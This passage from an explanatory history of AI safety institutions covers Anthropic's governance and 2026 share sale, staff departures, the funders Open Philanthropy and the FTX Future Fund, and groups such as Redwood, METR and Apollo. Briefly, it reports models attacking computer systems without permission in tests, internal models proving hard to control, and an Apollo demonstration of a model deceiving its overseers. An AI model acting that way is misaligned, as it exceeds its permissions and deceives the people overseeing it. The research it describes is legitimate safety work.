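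Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on this problem. According to the *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes, Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley said that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Alexander describes years of office politics between Amodei's safety faction and Brockman's business faction, with Brockman usually winning.

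Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Jaan Tallinn led the first investment round of $124 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in 2022, before it collapsed.

Anthropic's founders wanted people without shares to choose the company's directors, but they did not want a charity to own it. In 2023 Anthropic therefore gave a special class of stock to a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect their own successors. At first they could choose one director, and the number grew in stages to four out of seven. The trustees can advise the company and replace directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management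 or strategy.

Some of the Trust's limits were visible before Anthropic sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the rules as they stood on 7 October 2026. One of the four directors chosen by the Trust had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. For more than four months, the Trust's directors could not outvote the others, though the trustees could have changed this by filling the seat. The agreement that governs the Trust was also not public, so outsiders could not check when shareholders might amend or dissolve it.

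The trustees are not fully independent either. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to take a senior job at Anthropic. A trustee who might want such a job has a reason not to annoy the management. The four trustees in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, who had endorsed MIRI's book. Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

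### What the share sale changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion and valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic divided its stock into five classes, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to prevent the new shareholders from taking control.

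| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires | Yes |

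The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* points out that Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes before Class F. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 847 million shares make up about 5 per cent of the company. The seven founders therefore own roughly a tenth of Anthropic between them, but have just over half the votes. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company and the same number of votes.

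If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the vote of the Class A shareholders. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace every director at once.

These rules protect the mission from shareholders much better than they protect it from the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust. OpenAI's employees had that power informally in 2023 and used it to restore the chief executive. Anthropic's employees may be more concerned about safety, but most also own shares, whose price they can now see every day.

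Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that it might make decisions that hurt profits. Its example, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), was its choice to use its computers for research and safety instead of developing image and video generators. That choice has a cost, but a modest one compared with a long pause. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down together and will not slow down alone. In the filing, Anthropic also treats AI that speeds up AI research as essential to its business.

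### The strains of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a public post, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, summarises his criticisms of each employer. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it well but kept racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Altman had made the same argument in 2015, but OpenAI was now one of the rivals.

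Researchers who left OpenAI had given similar warnings before, but this time senior people who were staying in their jobs publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that the most senior employees were the most worried. He thought they kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development.

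Both companies responded by pausing some training while they investigated tests in which their models had attacked real computer systems without permission. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit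 that tests AI models, and that talking to METR was his job.

The accounts are partly compatible. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Without seeing the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. The three also wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals might discourage colleagues from disagreeing about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the rules, because staff who are unsure what is forbidden will avoid anything close to it.

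*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

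The report does not show how many employees hold these views. If they are right, the companies have reached the point at which their founders hoped to stop and check. In its reply, Anthropic also identifies a weakness in safeguards on releases, such as the OpenAI Foundation's power to block one, because a dangerous model may do harm inside the company before its release. Yoshua Bengio had by then urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

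### Are the warnings marketing?

Many commentators do not believe the companies are sincere when they say they fear AI. Alexander's October 2026 essay distinguishes several versions of this accusation. One is that companies call their products dangerous as advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Another is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which a few large companies persuade the government that only they can be trusted with AI, and the resulting rules shut out everyone else.

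Alexander replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Bengio has never worked for a frontier company, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people. Coxon and Kokotajlo risked large sums by leaving or speaking out. Yann LeCun, who is not worried, has a financial interest in AI because he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

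Alexander also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology and had no company to promote. Altman's and Legg's early statements support the same point, since Altman published his before OpenAI existed and Legg made his when DeepMind was a tiny start-up. Alexander adds that such a plot would be extremely foolish. A company that says its product may kill its customers invites hostile laws and lawsuits. By November, Hiscott and Hendrycks were reporting suits against AI companies over loss of control.

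This is strong evidence that the founders did not invent the fear to sell a product, but weaker evidence about how they use it now. Someone can sincerely believe in a danger and still find that the belief helps with recruitment, or favour regulation that suits their company. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that alignment research at companies which set out to prevent extinction has ended up solving the problem of "building a product that people will pay for". Some alignment research serves both aims, so outsiders cannot easily tell which aim a company has in funding it.

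The critics of November 2026 mostly avoided the version that Alexander attacked. According to *What just happened?*, safety researchers had for years rarely criticised these companies in public. The day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served itself. More than 1,000 people signed, including Nate Soares of MIRI and Max Tegmark of FLI. Both think the danger is real, and they object that Anthropic is building the technology even though it believes this too.

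A bill that Anthropic drafted, which leaked in the autumn of 2026, offers some evidence about its lobbying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the bill stronger than an existing federal proposal in some respects and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. A company trying only to escape regulation would not have offered the stronger parts, but replacing many state laws with one federal law would have been convenient for Anthropic.

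## Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund: the large donors

The nonprofits and university centres that studied catastrophic risk from advanced AI could not sell shares to pay for their work, as the frontier AI companies could. For most of the past decade, their largest donors were a married couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna. For about nine months in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried looked likely to match their giving. A founder had few other sources of funding if neither the couple nor Bankman-Fried would support them.

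Moskovitz and Tuna started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and worked with GiveWell to decide where its money should go. This partnership became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. From 2014 until the renaming, it directed more than $4 billion to causes including global health, farm animal welfare and AI, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

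### Choosing AI

GiveWell's staff had been talking to the Singularity Institute since 2011, partly because many GiveWell readers were interested in it. They already knew the arguments when they began to study global catastrophic risks, so they first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had not taken up those arguments. Open Philanthropy's early review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists conversations in 2014 with three senior researchers, including Stuart Russell. The staff then paused their investigation until they could attend the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. They found very little money in the field. MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and Elon Musk had just given $10 million.

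The staff could not tell how many signatories of the conference's open letter were worried about losing control of AI, but they thought the letter was a reason for concern regardless. Either experts shared the worry, or the people best placed to examine the danger had signed without thinking about it. The second possibility is a weak reason for concern, because inattention is not evidence that a danger is real. The argument also leaves out people like Bart Selman, who had thought about an AI takeover and was not very worried.

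In 2016 Karnofsky made the full case in a later essay with the same main title, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He used Open Philanthropy's three criteria for choosing a cause: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it) and tractability (whether a donor's money is likely to help).

Karnofsky considered the cause important because of the prospect of "transformative AI", AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance of it arriving within 20 years, an estimate that looks cautious a decade later. He expected AI to do more good than harm, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely. A small probability was enough for him because Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", which means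 backing projects that will probably fail but would do enough good if they succeeded to justify the risk.

On neglectedness, he found that Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI and that no other private donor of similar size was focusing on the risk. His main doubt had been tractability, because transformative AI might be more than a century away, in which case research on current methods could easily be useless. He changed his mind partly because current methods were more likely to matter if transformative AI came within 20 years. Researchers had also shown him specific problems to work on, such as how to stop a learning system from tampering with the sensor that measures its reward.

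Karnofsky thought a donor could easily do harm in this field. Publicity had already produced some crude stories about AI risk, and these could lead to premature regulation. He committed more senior staff time to AI than to any other subject that year, but not necessarily more money, because he was not sure he could find enough large projects to fund.

The larger sums came later. Longterm Wiki quotes an outside count of about $46 million spent on AI safety in 2023. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The outside count may use a narrower definition, so part of the increase after 2023 could come from a difference in what was counted. Commitments also exceed current spending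 because many cover several years. For example, Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will receive its latest $68 million over three years.

Emily Oehlsen, who leads this work, gives two main reasons for the increase. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and she wants organisations to have time to grow before other large donors arrive. She also says staff time is still the main constraint on giving more.

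### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on anything OpenAI would do with the money. Open Philanthropy had proposed the partnership when OpenAI asked about funding for safety research.

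Open Philanthropy's staff reasoned that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation devoted only to reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, which would let him encourage alignment research from inside and learn how the field was changing. Open Philanthropy could also introduce OpenAI's staff to groups such as Bostrom's. Its staff hoped that close ties with a leading AI laboratory would make safety research more respectable.

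Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought that OpenAI was the one gaining respectability from Open Philanthropy's grant. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement. The money probably mattered more than he supposed, since it made up nearly a quarter of everything OpenAI's donors gave. His point about endorsement still holds, because donors who trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement had a new reason to see OpenAI as a safety project.

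The grant also involved close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy was relying on its advisers' opinion of which AI laboratories mattered, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, though none of this shows that the grant was a mistake.

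Such ties would be harder for readers to discover today. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI announcement, the organisation generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones to protect people's privacy. Staff must still declare their ties internally, and Open Philanthropy says its lawyers can then require an independent review or tell someone to withdraw from the decision. Outsiders cannot check whether these rules work well.

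Karnofsky left OpenAI's board after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, later became a director and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* points out that it is very hard to show what difference any director made, because nobody knows what the board would have done otherwise. The seat gave Open Philanthropy information and a vote, though the majority that dismissed Altman could not keep him out.

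### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he had gone into business to earn money for charity. His foundation launched the Future Fund in late February 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund promised at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, previously of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with a team of three, including William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism.

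The FTX Future Fund wanted to test quick ways of giving away large sums. Its open call gave people three weeks to apply and attracted more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69. The fund also gave budgets to part-time grantmakers, called regrantors. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) explains that large funders often do not know about the best opportunities, while people in a particular field might. By April there were more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Beckstead's staff usually approved the regrantors' choices within 72 hours, checking mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest.

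By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. More than half of the money went to 25 projects that the staff picked themselves, so the system was less decentralised than it sounded. Only $20 million went to projects classed as AI, compared with $34 million for effective altruism and $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophe. Fortune (2022) gives a total of $160 million by 1 September. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a *New York Times* figure of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, but this presumably includes the roughly $500 million that FTX invested in Anthropic.

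Some applicants could find out little about the fund, even for routine paperwork. In a comment on the fund's announcement, an administrator at the University of California, Irvine wrote that the university could not confirm the foundation's charitable status, which state law and university rules required it to do. Others asked for a postal address. Answers to these questions would not have revealed a fraud.

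In November 2022 FTX's customers tried to withdraw deposits that it could not repay. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they had fundamental questions about the honesty of the business that had paid for their work. They expected the fund to break many of its promises to grantees. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

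Commenters on the resignation asked whether anyone should have known. Several former staff of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, recalled that a group of employees had left together in 2018. One described Bankman-Fried's "flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards". Another thought parts of the story were exaggerated and that he had mainly been reckless and unpleasant to work for. The commenter who first told the story believed that prominent effective altruists had known about the dispute, and feared making powerful enemies by discussing it. People who knew about the bitter dispute did not necessarily know about the fraud, but they would have had good reason to investigate Bankman-Fried before depending on him as a donor.

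### Promised money and paid money

Grantees still waiting for payments did not receive them. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, had a grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, and its leaders told staff that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. ProPublica had other income to continue the work, but a researcher living on a single grant might not.

Grantees who had already received their money also risked losing it. Under bankruptcy law, the people winding up a failed company can sometimes demand the return of gifts it made before it failed, so that they can repay its creditors. According to Nover, in *Hard Numbers*, those winding up FTX considered recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety. A court-appointed independent examiner later found that FTX's companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The lawyers pursued the largest first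 and concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of recovering. *FTX Examiner Report* states that they recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without a lawsuit.

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, repaid $26.8 million, which according to its *EV updates* was everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They used either FTX's own money or money from donors who had agreed to this use, so that new donors would not pay for the settlement. A law firm they hired found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known of the fraud.

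The deadline for new claims in the American court passed in November 2024, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains. Until then, careful grantees had to keep the value of their FTX grants in reserve in case they had to repay it. Some still felt uneasy afterwards. One commenter had given away the whole value of a small grant, and another, in New Zealand, was waiting for a six-year limit there to expire.

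### A higher bar for everyone

The collapse also hurt organisations that had never taken money from FTX, because they now had to compete with its former grantees for Open Philanthropy's money. Moskovitz's shares in Facebook's parent company had also fallen in value. In November 2022 Karnofsky announced a pause on most new commitments on AI, biological risks and the growth of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy honoured its existing promises and invited FTX's grantees to apply for funding. It later spent $753,162 to help some of them change careers.

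During the pause, Karnofsky's staff ranked nearly every grant they had made in these areas over 18 months, along with some by FTX's funders, and sorted them into tiers. They also worked out a sustainable budget. With an annual return of 5 per cent after inflation, a foundation that spends 8 per cent of its original capital each year will last about 20 years, and one that spends 5.5 per cent will last about 50. In January 2023 Karnofsky reported that only 40 to 70 per cent of the dollars given in the previous 18 months would meet the new standard. He stressed that the rest had not been bad grants. But a group that had planned for a renewal could lose it because of a fraud at a company it had nothing to do with.

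Effective Ventures made the clearest organisational changes. It began to check donors more thoroughly, hired more lawyers and decided to turn its projects into separate legal entities. Sharing one charity had saved the projects administrative work but exposed them all to any claim against it. Finding a wider mix of donors was harder, because FTX's collapse had removed the only new donor who might have rivalled Moskovitz and Tuna.

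### One donor's share of the field

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list compiled in mid-2026, attributes about $400 million of the $554 million in AI safety funding it records for 2025, or 72 per cent, to Coefficient Giving. The compiler expects Coefficient Giving to supply $1 billion of roughly $1.78 billion in 2026, or 56 per cent. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because one funder gives to another. The list also leaves out what the AI companies spend on their own safety research.

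Critics worry that a donor this large will narrow what people study. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* offers some evidence for this, quoting an analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2024. About 68 per cent went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what existing models can do. But the analysis covers only one year and a small part of that year's $168 million. Over a longer period, the same donor has funded MIRI's mathematics, Russell's work on human values and Bostrom's institute. In 2026 it granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It has also given an initial $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

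However, most of these people already saw the problem much as Open Philanthropy did. In 2016 Karnofsky noted that most organisations working on AI risk had ties to effective altruism and few to mainstream AI research. A founder with a very different idea can apply, but does not know what standard it has to meet. Commenting on Karnofsky's January 2023 post, a researcher from a group that helps start charities wrote that this uncertainty made them hesitate to start new organisations. Others asked Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers, or at least to tell each grantee its own tier. One commenter warned that a public ranking would mislead people, because the staff had ranked particular grants and not whole organisations.

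It is harder to judge whether such a donor discourages dissent, since people who keep quiet to protect a grant leave no record of it. The public cases are mildly reassuring. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI although it doubted the research, and Moskovitz gave MIRI money even after it turned to campaigning. Several leaders of organisations that depended on such grants argued with Karnofsky under their own names. But MIRI was famous and had other donors. A young researcher with only one funder takes a greater risk by offending it, as the commenter who feared making enemies over Bankman-Fried understood.

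Open Philanthropy has accepted part of this criticism since at least 2017. In a footnote to its page on the OpenAI grant, it warned that an organisation which gets most of its money from one donor may become "accountable primarily to us". The donor must then either give advice that may be bad and that nobody else balances, or leave the organisation with almost no accountability. Open Philanthropy limits its support for GiveWell's running costs to 20 per cent of the total. Yet Resolution says that Coefficient Giving will at first be its only funder.

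It has also responded by bringing in more donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million that year from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantees therefore depend less on one fortune, but they still depend on one group's judgement because the same staff advise the new donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts roughly 110 full-time staff, about 70 of whom work for Coefficient Giving. Its grantmakers also move faster now, which helps new organisations but gives colleagues fewer chances to disagree. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and Tsimerman's took 12 days from the first conversation.

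### The newer money

Several other funders had become important by 2026, but much of the money that people expected from them was still uncertain.

| Source | Given or promised | Planned or hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025 | $20 million to $40 million in 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | More than $60 million in 2025 | About $350 million in 2026, projected from the first half of the year |
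| OpenAI Foundation | $130 million in grants so far | $1 billion for all causes in 2026, of which perhaps $250 million for AI safety |
| Anthropic's founders | A promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares | An unknown amount for work on AI risk |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. It is much smaller than Coefficient Giving, and Tallinn's priorities are different. He wants to fund both good uses of AI and efforts to restrict it, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Longview mostly advises other wealthy donors. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz both contributed to another new fund, Lightcone Commons, so new funds do not always bring in new donors.

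Government grants have been less important to these organisations. Karnofsky found in 2016 that some government funders were interested but heavily constrained. The US National Science Foundation later opened a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, partly with Open Philanthropy's money, and Britain's AI Security Institute also funds outside research. Governments can fund a programme for decades, but ministers and officials choose what it studies.

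The OpenAI Foundation could outspend all the other donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) calls it the largest nonprofit in the United States. The $1 billion it plans to give away in 2026 is less than 1 per cent of its assets. Its programme on "AI resilience" includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of that money will go to catastrophic risk from AI. Its board is almost the same as OpenAI's, so a nonprofit that wants to test or criticise OpenAI's models would be asking for money from people who oversee the company.

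Anthropic's founders could eventually give even more. They have promised to give away shares worth about $120 billion at the price investors paid in November 2026. The promise does not by itself commit any of this to AI risk, and the shares could lose much of their value before the founders give them away. Some of Anthropic's employees may also give. Resolution's founders hope for an "enormous influx" of donations from both companies' wealth, while Coefficient Giving says it is unclear how much will arrive and when. If the money comes, safety organisations will depend on donors whose wealth grows with the AI companies' share prices, so any organisation that persuaded governments to halt AI development would make its own donors poorer.

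## Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research: independent organisations that study existing models

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers founded several dozen small AI safety organisations, most of them nonprofits. They did so partly because the technology had changed. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable essays and simple programs. Outsiders could soon use it over the internet for a small fee, and other groups published smaller models that ran on rented computers. A team of five could now experiment on systems with fairly general abilities, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom had only been able to imagine.

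Open Philanthropy was also looking for safety projects to fund, and in 2022 the FTX Future Fund approved some grants within days. Many founders were glad to avoid working within a university or an AI company. Oxford's freeze on Bostrom's institute had shown how badly a university could cope with a growing research group. The companies hired quickly and had the best models, but their managers decided what safety staff could work on and publish. A nonprofit could choose its own subjects, though it had no frontier model of its own to study.

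### Five foundings

Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito founded Redwood Research as a nonprofit in Berkeley in 2021. Shlegeris had worked at MIRI, whose leaders had by then lost faith in its research. The founders wanted to do practical experiments on language models to learn about more capable ones. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $25 million between 2021 and 2023. In its first large project, Redwood tried to train a model to continue stories without ever having someone get hurt. Its staff later admitted that their first account of the results had been too positive.

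From 2023 Redwood concentrated on what its staff call AI control, the study of how a company could safely use a model without being sure that it was aligned. The answer depends heavily on how the company runs its systems, so this research has brought Redwood closer to AI companies. In 2024 Redwood published a large study with Anthropic.

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another Berkeley nonprofit, in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, where he had led alignment research. He wanted to work on theory, which needed few staff and little computing power. ARC received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation. After FTX collapsed, ARC said it would return the whole grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the bankruptcy court decided.

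Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, joined ARC in 2022 and started a second team for model evaluation, which means testing AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude, her team tested early versions and found that they could not gather resources and keep themselves running without human help. Her team had little in common with ARC's theorists and soon outgrew them, so in 2023 it became a separate nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. ARC continued with theory, but Christiano left in 2024 to lead safety work at a new US government institute.

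METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme run by the conference organisation TED. METR's share was $17 million, according to Longterm Wiki. Its staff first measured what AI agents could do on a computer, and companies adopted safety policies based on METR's idea that safeguards should increase with a model's measured abilities. METR says its researchers now also study whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether developers would notice and contain such behaviour.

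Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, in 2022, the year Hendrycks finished his doctorate at Berkeley. They gave it a broader purpose than the other four organisations. It does its own research, lends computing power to academics and tries to influence public opinion. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5 million in its first year. In 2024 its political arm co-sponsored a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor vetoed. During that campaign, critics pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing and might have gained customers from the law. He gave up his stake. He was also advising Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, for a salary of one dollar.

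Marius Hobbhahn and several colleagues started Apollo Research in London in May 2023. They were worried about models that appear aligned while hiding their real aims. In Apollo's first year, the staff prepared a demonstration for the British government's AI Safety Summit showing that a language model under pressure could deceive the people it worked for (Apollo Research, 2024). Apollo began with an existing charity, Rethink Priorities, as its fiscal sponsor, much as GovAI did after leaving Oxford. Co-founder Lee Sharkey led Apollo's team on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and later left for Goodfire, an interpretability company.

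Apollo has since become more commercial. It offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and its 2025 conflict-of-interest rules cover investments in Apollo as well as grants. The rules on investments suggest that Apollo is not a charity, since charities have no shares to sell.

### Where the founders and staff came from

A small group with no spare managers can rarely train people from scratch, so much of the training has come from short fellowships. The best known is MATS, originally the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme, which began in 2021 with support from a Stanford student initiative and is now an independent nonprofit. Participants spend about three months doing research under a mentor who already works in the field, often at one of the organisations in this section or at a frontier AI company. Hobbhahn took part shortly before he started Apollo.

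MATS reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10 per cent founded an organisation in the field. These figures are high for a programme of a few months, but they do not measure how much difference MATS made. It accepts a very small share of applicants and prefers people who already have skills and a strong interest in AI safety, many of whom would have worked in the field anyway. If 60 out of 100 participants would have entered the field without MATS, and 80 do so after taking part, the programme brought in 20 more people.

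The figures also depend on what MATS counts. Alumni who joined a frontier AI company's safety team are working on AI safety, although some critics would say they are helping the company compete. Three alumni who start one group together count as three founders, and the group may close within a year. MATS has an interest in good results, and alumni who left the field have less reason to answer its questions.

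MATS is probably better than most programmes at placing people, because employers know its name. Fellowships like it will probably produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026. Most are young and need supervision, but the organisations have too few senior people to supervise them. More such fellowships would do little to fix that shortage. A founder who wants an experienced researcher usually has to hire one from a frontier AI company.

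Barnes explains that METR has to compete with AI companies on pay because its staff must understand the newest methods well enough to judge a company's arguments that its model is safe. These arguments increasingly depend on details of how the company trained the model.

### What an evaluator needs from the company

An outside evaluator can do very little without the company's help. It needs permission to test a model before release and information about how the company trained it, and it may also need money. The company can refuse all of these, and it doesn't have to invite the same evaluator back. Yet an evaluator that never publishes bad news is useless to the public. OpenAI says one reason to accept outside evaluation is that it guards against the tendency of a company's own staff to confirm what they already believe. The company can also gain a reputation for openness, even if the evaluator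 sees little.

METR and Apollo have dealt with this difficulty in different ways, most clearly over money.

| | METR | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by AI companies | Refuses it, but accepts large amounts of free model use | Normally asks for the market rate, and refuses any fee that depends on the result |
| Other money it refuses | Gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction | Separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
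| Staff with ties to a company | Reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest | Keeps anyone with a financial interest out of that evaluation |
| Publication | Has accepted agreements that required OpenAI's approval | Starts each project at its strictest level of secrecy and redacts sensitive information |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out its rules. Apollo wants evaluation to become an ordinary industry, with clients paying for it as companies pay for audits, so that evaluators can grow without waiting for donors. But the law requires large companies to have their accounts audited, and an accountant who approves false accounts can lose the right to practise. An AI company that dislikes its evaluator can stop buying its services. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies took fees from the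 banks whose bonds they rated and gave top ratings to many bonds that failed, even though none of the fees openly depended on the rating.

METR avoids this by relying on donations, and its *Why donate?* credits this independence with letting it follow the most promising research. One of its experiments, which an AI company would probably not have funded, found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. METR also has an unusually wide range of donors for this field, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. Coefficient Giving is not among the donors it names.

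But METR is not fully independent either. The companies give it free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money, and they can withdraw it. METR also accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

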